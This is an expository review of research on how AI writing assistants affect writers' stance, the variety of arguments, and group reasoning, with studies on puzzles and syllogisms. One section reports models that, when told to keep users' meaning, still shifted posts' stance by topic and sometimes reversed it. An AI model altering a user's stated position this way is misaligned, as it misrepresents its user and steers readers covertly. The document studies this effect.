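Finally, the researchers measured different things. Readers who cannot tell which side a muddled paragraph supports may rate its author near the middle. A clearer version with the same claims would then make the author seem more extreme. This may account for part of the 4.5-point rise, but readers' impressions also became less accurate, when they should have become more accurate if AI had only made people's real opinions easier to see.

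An average can also hide neutralised texts. Suppose ten writers each seem to be 30 points from the middle of the scale. An assistant makes two of their texts completely neutral and moves the other eight 13 points further out. On average, the writers then seem 4.4 points more extreme, even though two of the ten texts no longer express a stance.

A better experiment would ask everyone for their opinion first, then decide at random whether the assistant receives it. It would use both kinds of question and have people rate the same texts that a model labels. If the assistant still produced more neutral essays even when given the writer's view, the worry about lost advocacy would be much better supported.

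### A pull towards one side

An edit can weaken one person's stance and strengthen another's. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they asked nine language models to improve posts or turn arguments into posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. To measure stance, they trained classifiers to score each text from 0 (closer to human texts against) to 1 (closer to human texts in favour).

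The direction in which the models shifted a text's stance depended on the topic. When improving posts, for example, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model with freely available weights, shifted them towards feminism and away from atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. The shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the models' answers when asked directly for their opinions, but the two did not match on every topic. The models' answers were favourable to atheism, yet their edits tended to shift posts against it.

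Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a simple version of such an edit with the formula *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*. Here *x* is the stance of the original post, *ν* is the position the assistant pulls posts towards, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original stance remains. If *ν* is 0.5, the edit makes every post more neutral. If *ν* is 0.8, it affects each side differently, as this invented example with *m* = 0.7 shows.

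| Original post | After a pull towards 0.5 | After a pull towards 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly against (0.2) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Mildly in favour (0.6) | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Strongly in favour (0.9) | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The pull towards 0.8 removes much of opponents' stance and makes mild supporters firmer. This harms a group that relies on opposed advocates more than softening both sides equally would. If an assistant treated letters about the high street in this way, the council would still hear a strong case for closing it, but the case against would sound half-hearted. The formula cannot describe an assistant that makes both sides sound more extreme, because it never moves opponents and supporters further apart.

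Editing sometimes reversed a post's stance. This still happened with gpt-5.6-luna, a newer OpenAI model, but less often.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | gpt-5.6-luna: against to in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
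| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear energy | 27.3% | 0.5% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

These figures probably overstate how often a human reader would see a reversal. The classifiers had no neutral category, so a post that had only become vague was still assigned to one side. They also misclassified 18% of human posts on feminism, although Tsirtsis and colleagues edited only posts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. A model that removes insults from a hostile post may make it resemble a supportive one without changing its claim.

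But on most of these topics, more posts crossed in one direction than in the other, which would not be expected if the models had simply made posts vague. The researchers also checked the method by adding political viewpoints to the models' instructions. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting real changes in stance.

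Writers may also come to agree with what an assistant suggests. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports on a study in which biased suggestions swayed users' beliefs. A writer swayed this way might no longer want to defend their original view in a meeting.

Small edits could add up when people read one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a network in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see in others' posts. If everyone gives their original opinion the same weight, *λ*, and influence balances out across the network, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from one round of edits multiplied by (1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

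Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, on the "against" side, *λ* is 0.3, *m* is 0.7, and the assistant pulls opinions towards 0.8. One round of edits raises the average expressed opinion by 0.12. The multiplier is about 1.37, so the average opinion eventually rises by about 0.16, to 0.56, which is on the "for" side. In simulations using part of the Twitter network, with 60% of users relying on AI, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

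People in this model move towards whatever they read and never ask for reasons, and the assistant edits its users' posts in every round. Real readers might notice that opponents of a policy had started to sound oddly mild, or ask one of them what they really thought. The model applies best where people see many short posts and seldom reply, and worst in a committee whose members can question one another.

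## Do AI writing assistants narrow the pool of arguments?

The argument pool shrinks when writers give the same reasons, whether or not their wording or verdicts become more alike. Texts written by language models alone share the same reasons far more than texts written by people do. People who write with an assistant also lose some variety, but in experiments so far the loss is much smaller and seems to depend on whether the assistant supplies the ideas or only helps express them.

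### Five models answer the same question

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, took 195 debates from Room for Debate, a New York Times series that ended in 2018, and 61 forums from the magazine Boston Review. In both, editors put one question to several writers. The researchers collected 1,039 human essays from the newspaper and 448 longer ones from the magazine, and left out questions whose answers change quickly. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. The researchers prompted them in three ways:

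- **Default:** the model receives only the question and writes one essay. The researchers repeat this several times.
- **Diverse:** the model writes a whole set of essays at once, with instructions to vary the claims, reasons and structure as much as possible.
- **Guided:** the model receives the main argument, background and tone of one human contributor, and writes the essay as that person would.

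Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main and supporting arguments from each essay. It then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues usually counted equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs as matches.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. With the default prompt, all five models gave much the same answer, that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease but give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers also argued this. Others wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, that advertisers sustain the obsession by exploiting social anxieties, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

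### How to count unique arguments

An argument is more likely to have a match in a large group than in a small one, so a fair comparison needs samples of the same size. Kim and colleagues define a group's unique rate as the share of arguments that would have no match in a random sample of *m* arguments from the group:

*U* = (1/*n*) × Σ [C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of arguments in the group, *d* is the number of matches an argument has, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The sum runs over all arguments. Once an argument is in the sample, there are C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) ways to choose the rest, and C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) of them avoid all its matches. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the argument is unique in the sample.

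For nine arguments sampled five at a time, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose the other four.

| Matches in the group | Choices that avoid them all | Chance of being unique |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 1 |
| 1 | 35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

Suppose three of the nine arguments have no match, two match each other, and the other four all match one another. The unique rate is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.07) / 9, or about 48%.

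The unique rate measures repetition, which is not quite the same as the size of the pool. If five models all give the same argument, their unique rate is zero. It is also zero if two give one argument and three give another, although the pool is then twice as large. In the invented high street example, a third of the advocates' reasons are unique and none of the neutral writers' are, but the neutral letters still contain four reasons.

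### What the models repeated

| | Human writers | Models with the default prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Unique supporting arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |
| Essays with a strong stance, New York Times | 76.1% | 63.4% |
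| Neutral essays, New York Times | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The figures for stance cover the 97 newspaper debates with two clear sides. The figures for supporting arguments cover 16 newspaper debates and 16 magazine forums in which several essays shared a main argument, so they measure whether people who agree on a conclusion also give the same reasons for it.

The 3.4% figure makes the models look more repetitive than they are. In each debate, the researchers kept every human writer's main argument but only one representative main argument per model, so an unusual answer that a model gave on one attempt probably dropped out of the comparison. The figure is therefore good evidence that models from rival companies have the same most common answer, but weaker evidence that they rarely give others.

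The result for supporting arguments depends on what counts as a match. If only equivalent arguments count as matches, 94.9% of the human writers' supporting arguments and 60.6% of the models' are unique. The gap is still more than 30 percentage points, but most of the models' arguments are now unique. A group that cares about fine differences between arguments would therefore lose less than the 9.1% figure suggests.

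The models' supporting arguments were also more general. One human writer used Hurricane Sandy to show what happens when a government neglects flood protection. A model, writing about sex offenders, relied on what "research indicates" without naming any research. This matters for questions like the one about the high street, where the most easily overlooked reasons concern a particular water main and a particular route to the hospital.

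### Asking for variety

With the diverse prompt, the models repeated themselves much less. The unique rate among each model's main arguments ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, which was higher than the human rate. The models can therefore produce a wide range of arguments, but don't do so by default.

A typical model's diverse essays included 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that the human writers had made. All five models together covered 73.9%. They included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

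A set of deliberately varied essays from one model covers only half of the human arguments, but people don't cover one another's arguments very well either. If 65.3% of human arguments have no match in a sample of five writers, only about 35% have a match among the other four. The two measures count arguments somewhat differently, but the varied essays seem to cover the human arguments at least as well as a few more human writers would.

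The models also generated arguments that none of the human writers had made. When the question was whether restaurants should put salt shakers on tables, three of the five models generated an argument for removing them to reduce how much sodium people eat, and none of the six human writers made that argument. Each newspaper debate had only about five contributors, so other people might well have made such arguments if they had taken part.

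This variety is available to someone who asks for a set of essays. But if 200 residents each ask an assistant for one letter, none of them has a reason to request an argument that the others will not receive.

### Invited writers and unassisted models

The main limitation of these results is that nobody used the models as assistants. The default prompt resembles pasting in a question and submitting the answer unchanged. A person who has an opinion, adds an example from work and deletes a paragraph they dislike would probably produce a less typical essay.

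The human writers were also unusual, because editors had invited them to a debate and had good reason to choose people who would say different things. Five randomly chosen New York Times readers would probably have repeated one another more, so the human figures may be too high a standard for ordinary groups.

Using a model as judge is less of a problem for the main arguments than for stance. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of arguments themselves. The judge agreed with each of them 93% of the time on whether a pair matched, and they agreed with each other 90% of the time. For stance, one researcher labelled 20 essays and agreed with the judge on 70% of them, so the gap between 76.1% and 63.4% is less certain than the gaps in unique arguments.

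Some of the older debates may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at the six most recent Boston Review forums, several of which appeared after some of the models' training had ended. In those forums, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. The gap remained large, although six forums is a small sample.

Kim and colleagues also point out that a distinctive argument isn't necessarily a good one. One contributor to the cleanliness debate argued that rigid control in suburban life is futile because grace comes from accepting life's messiness. No other human essay made this argument, but it would be of little use to a health department.

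### People who write with an assistant

The first well-known experiment on this question used models that are now very old. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each of 100 sessions, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. In the assisted essays, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations and accept one.

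Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested from either model, and each model wrote about a third of the text. But only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The researchers used another model to summarise each essay as a list of key points, then grouped similar points. Essays written with InstructGPT had 3% to 9% fewer distinct points than essays written without a model, depending on how similar two points had to be to count as the same.

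InstructGPT's five suggestions were more alike than GPT-3's, which suggests that training on human feedback reduced the variety. Kim and colleagues found that six automatic evaluators, including two trained on human preferences, tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones. For one of the six, the preference among human-written essays could have been due to chance. Developers who use such evaluators to train a model may teach it to avoid unusual arguments.

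Padmakumar and He traced the loss to the text that InstructGPT wrote. The points people wrote themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. This fits the small size of the effect, because a person who writes two-thirds of an essay still contributes most of its arguments. It also suggests that the loss would grow if people let the assistant write more. One weakness is that writers had to request at least five suggestions per essay, which some might not otherwise have done.

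*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gives some support to the idea that AI assistants affect the text more than the writer. Students with access to AI wrote better essays that contained detectable AI text, but when they wrote without AI a week later, those traces were gone. The disappearance of AI text does not show that their arguments were as varied as before.

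A more recent experiment found a small effect with much stronger models. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed argumentative and creative essays by 247 people. Some wrote alone, some received short comments from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and some received comments from both. The average similarity between key points was 0.735 for people who wrote alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), but it is hard to translate a rise of 0.013 into a number of arguments.

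With two assistants, similarity was 0.737, almost the same as with none. Each assistant had its own role. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and worked on persuasiveness, while the other commented on logic and evidence. The gap between one assistant and two could be due to chance (*p* = 0.065), and if it is real, the experiment cannot show whether the second assistant or the division of roles caused it. The assistants gave feedback of no more than 50 words at a time and did not draft essays, so the result probably understates what happens when people ask for a full draft.

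### Ideas or wording

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) separates help with ideas from help with wording. Native and non-native English speakers invented metaphors and explained them. Some had no AI, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and others invented the metaphor themselves and received AI help only with the explanation. The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the rest of its group, so a higher number means less variety.

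| | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI helped only with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

When AI suggested the metaphors, both groups' ideas became more alike, and the researchers could no longer detect the extra variety in the non-native speakers' ideas. When people invented their own metaphors and AI helped with the wording, the ideas kept nearly all of their variety. But when the researchers compared the explanations too, the texts AI had helped to word were more alike than those written without it. Someone who looked only at the finished texts might conclude that the ideas had converged when only the style had.

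A metaphor isn't an argument, and people may not be equally willing to borrow both. Still, the result suggests a practical difference between a resident who asks for reasons to close the high street and one who asks for help explaining the water main. People might choose the more harmful kind of help because it can improve their own writing. Independent raters generally found the metaphors more creative when AI had suggested them, even though the group's metaphors became less varied.

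### Petitions, course essays and newspapers

Data from outside the laboratory show clear changes in style but are less informative about arguments. The petition site Change.org introduced an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada received full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Australian petitions to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

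Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, from a base of 0.240. The typical petition became about 50% longer. Raters judged the new petitions better written and more persuasive, but they were no more likely to attract signatures or comments. The researchers estimate that AI had written more than half of the petitions in places with access.

This is the strongest evidence that assistants make public writing more uniform in practice. But the researchers compared every petition with every other from the same week and country, whatever its cause. Petitions about a local park and a national tax can share few arguments, so much of the added similarity probably comes from style and structure. The site also gave everyone the same model with the same hidden instructions, which would make texts more alike than if people had used different assistants in their own ways.

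Other comparisons suggest that style can change while content stays much the same. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) compared essays from an online course before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later essays were longer and had a less varied vocabulary, but a statistical analysis found no meaningful change in their topics. Topics are broader than arguments, though. Two letters about high-street trade share a topic even if one predicts that shops will lose customers and the other predicts that they will gain them.

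The effect can also differ between aspects of an essay. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analysed 6,875 essays in five conditions and found that AI made essays more alike in some respects but more varied in how many perspectives they included. AI reduced variety in the depth of argument with one prompt but increased it with a more specific one. But the study measured how much scores varied between essays, and essays could differ widely in how many perspectives they covered while all drawing on the same few.

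The effect on a group also depends on how many of its members use AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) estimates that 4.56% of opinion pieces in three leading US newspapers contained AI-generated text between June and September 2025, and most of these mixed human and AI writing. At that level, even a large loss of variety in the assisted pieces would have changed the newspapers' total pool of arguments very little. The same loss would have a much larger effect on Change.org, where AI wrote more than half of the petitions.

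### More claims than before, but fewer than a web search

Users also can't get more variety from an assistant than it can offer. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They divided the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how many distinct claims the models were effectively making.

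The measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of all claims that belong to each group. If four claims are equally common, the result is 4. If one of the four makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the result is about 2.6, because most of the text repeats one claim. A claim that a model makes once in a thousand answers therefore adds very little to the total.

In most model families, newer models made more varied claims than older ones. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621 for variety on average, but the top Google search results scored 3,110. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, and all the models' claims were more varied when they could draw on web pages. On topics specific to a country, the models' claims often matched English Wikipedia better than local-language Wikipedia, so a more varied answer may still leave out what local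 people know.

The rise over time is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, who found a great deal of repetition even in newer models. Wright and colleagues counted every factual claim in answers to many different prompts, while Kim and colleagues mainly compared what essays argued in response to the same prompt. A model's answers may include more facts about hygiene than its predecessor's and still always conclude that Americans should keep washing their hands but worry less.

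### Firm opinions with the same few reasons

Essays can still take sides while the pool of arguments shrinks. In *Argument Collapse*, models given the default prompt took a side in about 91% of their essays on two-sided questions, compared with 93% for the human writers. The models' positions were somewhat less firm, but the loss of stance was tiny compared with the loss of unique arguments.

The guided essays are a better test, because the models were told to defend a particular person's main argument. When five models wrote on behalf of the same person, 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique. When one model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% were unique, compared with 41.0% in those people's own essays. Each model's guided essays matched fewer than half of the supporting arguments that the people had originally given. Someone who tells an assistant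 only what they think may therefore get an essay that keeps their position but supports it with reasons other than their own.

Essays on opposite sides of a debate can give the same reasons. In 26 debates, Kim and colleagues compared essays that strongly supported a proposal with essays that strongly opposed it. About 12.7% of the supporting arguments in the models' essays matched an argument in the opposing essays, compared with 6.5% in the human essays. For example, model essays for and against applying Western child labour standards in developing countries both warned that a ban could push children into more dangerous informal work. The difference almost disappeared when only equivalent arguments counted as matches, so the essays shared themes more often than exact claims.

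Which loss matters more depends on how groups reason:

- **If biased advocates make good groups,** both losses matter, but a group whose members can talk may recover more easily from a loss of arguments, because members who still defend a side can supply the missing reasons when someone objects. In a written consultation, the lost arguments matter more.
- **If balanced writing serves groups better,** a weaker stance does little harm. The effect of repetition depends on how much people read. Someone who reads one essay loses nothing when other essays give the same reasons, and the models' essays contained about as many supporting arguments as the human ones (4.4 on average, against 4.6). Someone who reads twenty essays to find out what they have overlooked loses a great deal.
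- **If only the range of arguments matters,** the loss of stance is irrelevant, and the council should care only about which reasons reach it.

A smaller pool of arguments is therefore a loss on all three views whenever a group relies on many written contributions, while a weaker stance is a serious loss only on the first. A smaller pool is also harder to notice. A council that received 200 forceful letters about the high street, half on each side, would seem to have heard a vigorous debate, even if the letters contained only the four obvious reasons.

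## Do groups that argue reach better answers?

People who discuss a logic puzzle in a group solve it far more often than people who work alone, and most of the gain seems to come from the arguments they exchange. The gain is small on some other logic problems, and groups do worse on a few. On ethical questions, researchers have no right answer to measure a group's answer against.

### Four cards

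The best-known example is the Wason selection task, a card puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

To test the rule, you need to turn over A and 7, but most people choose only A, or A and 4. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

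*Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) cites research from 1970 in which about 9% of people solved the task alone. When Moshman and Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, about 75% succeeded. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) gives figures for two later studies, *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) and one by Mercier and colleagues in Japan. The last two columns of the table show the success rates expected for groups of five, one assuming a majority vote and the other assuming that one solver is enough to convince the rest.

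| Study | Alone | In groups | Expected from a majority vote | Expected if one solver is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 75% | under 1% | 38% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% | under 1% | 38% |
| Mercier and colleagues | 20% | 63% | 6% | 67% |

Voting cannot explain these results, because a group in which most people are wrong would vote for the wrong cards. The Japanese result is close to the truth-wins pattern in the last column, and Moshman and Geil's groups did better than that pattern. According to Massolo and Traversi, some groups found the answer when no member had it beforehand. For example, one member might have seen that the 4 was useless and another that the 7 was useful.

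The 9% in the first row comes from different people, tested decades earlier. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, put the individual success rate of Moshman and Geil's participants, or similar ones, at 10% to 20%. At 20%, two-thirds of groups of five would include someone who could solve the problem alone, so the groups' success would be less surprising.

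Maciejovsky and Budescu also replaced face-to-face discussion with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting incentives. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary group discussion and could apply what they learned to new problems. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and feedback about payoffs. Groups can therefore find the right cards without arguing, and their members don't always need a common interest. But bidders find out that an answer was wrong when they lose money on it, and people who disagree about a high street rarely get such clear feedback.

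### Arguments without a confident speaker

People who solve a puzzle may convince the others because they sound sure of themselves. To test this, Trouche and colleagues gave people printed arguments with no sign of how confident the writer was. The arguments came from earlier participants rather than an expert.

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three short problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. After each answer, they read an argument for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one in 40 cases, and switched in 18 of them (45%). Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one in 35 cases, and none switched.

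The next experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, but most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading one argument for the right answer, and 62 of those 65 could then explain it correctly. People who were very confident in their original answer switched about as often as the rest. Those who thought most highly of their own reasons switched more often (46% versus 30%).

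Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the argument's wording alone persuaded people. They changed the puzzle to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person, and the answer to that does depend on whether Linda is married. The same argument was now wrong, and only one of 26 people accepted it.

The researchers then studied real discussions among 98 students in Switzerland, who tried the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% solved it alone and 63% solved it after discussion. Eleven of the 22 groups included someone who had solved it alone, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of those groups, only one student had solved it, and that student convinced the others, who had all chosen the same wrong answer. Three more groups found the right answer even though no member had solved it alone.

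The researchers excluded one group that had a solver but rejected the solver's answer. Its members argued that a widower, say, might be neither "married" nor "not married". This is a good objection, and it shows how much a "demonstrable" answer depends on shared definitions. In disputes about public policy, people often disagree about the definitions too.

Among French ten-year-olds, arguments worked well on two arithmetic problems and less well on a third, a stamp version of the puzzle about a man who buys and sells the same horse twice.

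| | Two other problems | Stamp problem |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least one solver | 15 | 13 |
| Of these, groups that adopted the right answer | 14 | 8 |
| Groups in which a solver was not the most confident member | 12 | 7 |
| Of these, groups that adopted the right answer | 11 | 4 |

Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who had solved the stamp problem could do the sums correctly but could not explain what was wrong with the tempting answer. A correct calculation was often not enough to convince the others, as in Macchi and Bagassi's study of the horse puzzle.

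### Seeing an answer and hearing a reason

Groups might also improve because members see others' answers and copy the majority, or because they recheck their own work. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, separated these effects from argument. They seated 226 students at the University of Lyon in 12 groups of about 19. Each student worked alone for about five minutes on either the bat and ball problem or the Linda problem. Students in six groups then discussed the problem with their neighbours, while those in the other six could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak.

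The right answer spread quickly in the groups that talked. In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers did not make students improve any faster than they had alone. The right answer spread through talking groups even when few students had it at the start, only 2 of 14 on one occasion and 3 of 24 on another. In one talking group where nobody had found the answer before the discussion, nobody found it afterwards.

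The contrast was even sharper in online experiments by Claidière and colleagues. They told some people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer to the problem about Linda, and told others that 45 had chosen the wrong one. Nobody who had started with the usual wrong answer switched in either case. When the researchers added an argument for each answer, 62% switched to the right one if the majority supported it and 47% if the majority opposed it, a difference that could be due to chance.

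Authority had more effect than the number of people who held an answer. When the experimenters only told people the right answer, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when they also gave an argument. But people who can't explain an answer are unlikely to convince anyone else, and only 7 of the 22 who accepted it on authority could explain it fully, compared with 25 of the 40 who accepted it after also reading the argument.

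A complete written argument changed the minds of about 50% of people who had been wrong, while an incomplete one, which said only that Linda's marital status made no difference, changed the minds of 22%. An AI edit that shortened someone's reasoning in this way would remove more than half of the argument's effect while leaving the conclusion as firm as before.

A good argument can also stay persuasive as people pass it on. In another experiment, people read an argument, and those it convinced wrote their own version for the next participants. After eight rounds, the arguments were as persuasive as they had been at the start. Writers often rebuilt the reasoning in their own words, and some versions were fuller than the ones they had read.

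But a single argument per reader is usually not enough for the right answer to become common. Claidière and colleagues showed this with a model in which 10% of each new generation solve the problem alone. The others read *N* arguments by members of the previous generation. If at least one of these is correct, they accept it and can repeat it with probability *e*. The share with a correct argument, *p*, then settles where

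*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *e* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]

The expression in square brackets is the chance of reading at least one correct argument. In the experiment comparing complete and incomplete arguments, *e* was about 0.33 for complete arguments.

| Chance of accepting and repeating a correct argument | Each person reads 1 | Reads 3 | Reads 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 14% | 29% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 49% | 55% |
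| 0.9 | 53% | 91% | 91% |

Repetition can therefore be useful. Ten letters giving the same good reason add no more to the argument pool than one, but each reader is more likely to see that reason. This benefit depends on readers being able to tell good arguments from bad and reject the bad ones, as they did with these puzzles. Otherwise, repetition helps bad arguments too.

### Votes weighted by confidence

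A rival explanation is that discussion mainly lets a group give more weight to its more confident members. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of weighting with real discussions. If a member has a probability *c* of being right, the best weight for their vote is ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total.

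For example, one student is 76% sure that a suspect is innocent, and two others are 51% sure that the suspect is guilty. The first student's vote has a weight of 1.15, and the other two votes have weights of 0.04 each. A simple majority would find the suspect guilty, but the weighted vote favours innocence by 1.15 to 0.08.

Meyen and colleagues tested seven groups of three. Each member saw a different rapid series of red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin or one that gave red 60% of the time. The same coin produced all three series, so the members could pool what they knew. They first gave their own judgement and confidence, then discussed it and decided together.

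The groups chose the better-supported answer in 76.2% of rounds. A weighted vote of the members' first judgements would have matched that score, while a simple majority vote would have scored 66.7%. The groups' advantage over a simple majority would probably be smaller in ordinary decisions, because the researchers designed half of the rounds so that one confident member should outweigh two unsure ones. With so few groups, the advantage was also not significant on one of the two tests (*p* = 0.084). The groups gave their members more equal weight than the weighted vote did.

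This task leaves little room for argument. The disks flashed by too quickly for anyone to calculate the odds, so members could offer little more than an impression and how confident they were in it. That confidence was informative because people who felt surer usually had better evidence.

The puzzle about Linda is different, because weighted voting clearly does not fully explain the results. Before the Swiss discussions, students with the right answer had an average confidence of 73.7%, and those with a wrong answer 63.4%. The students chose their confidence from a list of phrases, so these figures are not exact probabilities, but treating them as probabilities gives weights of 1.03 and 0.55. Two typical wrong members would therefore outvote a typical solver by 1.10 to 1.03, and three would do so easily. In fact, all five solvers who faced a unanimous group won.

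Confidence can mislead groups even when an answer is provable. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 did when it was wrong. In a later study by Aramovich and Larson, people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it.

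Trouche and colleagues answer that some of these people may have guessed correctly from a list of options and so had no argument to offer. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a group whose members understand a problem and still hesitate to speak.

The two accounts seem to apply to different tasks. Argument explains more when a member can show the others why an answer is right, and confidence explains more when members have separate impressions that they can't fully share. Many public questions involve both kinds of task. For example, a resident can explain why ambulances use the high street, but may have only a feeling that shops would lose customers.

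The difference matters for AI-assisted writing because, in the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made writers seem more similar in confidence. If every member of a group sounds equally sure, a weighted vote becomes a simple majority vote. In the disk task, accuracy would then have fallen from 76.2% to 66.7%, even if nobody's stance had changed.

### Syllogisms that groups got wrong

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin described five models of how a group combines its members' answers. He found that the easier an answer is to demonstrate, the fewer members need to start with it for the group to adopt it. The table applies Massolo and Traversi's definitions of the models to a group of five choosing between two answers.

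| Model | When the group is right | If one of five is right | If two of five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | At least two-thirds start with the right answer | Wrong | No prediction |
| Proportionality | More than half start with it | Wrong | Wrong |
| Equiprobability | Each answer that any member gave is equally likely to win | 50% chance | 50% chance |
| Truth-supported wins | At least two start with it | Wrong | Right |
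| Truth wins | At least one starts with it | Right | Right |

Massolo and Traversi tested these models on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In their first study, 115 Argentine psychology students judged whether each of eight conclusions followed logically from its premises. They did this alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. Average accuracy rose from 71% alone to 78% in groups, then fell to 76% when they worked alone again.

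Some conclusions were believable and others were not. In one syllogism, the premises were that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because both premises could be true even if every writer were a famous woman. People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, a tendency called belief bias.

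The table compares the groups' results with those expected if five students had simply voted, assuming that students made mistakes independently and found both syllogisms of each type equally hard.

| Syllogism | Alone | Expected from a vote of five | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 83% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 63% | 73% | 88% |
| Invalid, believable | 51% | 52% | 44% |
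| Invalid, unbelievable | 88% | 99% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 80% | 78% |

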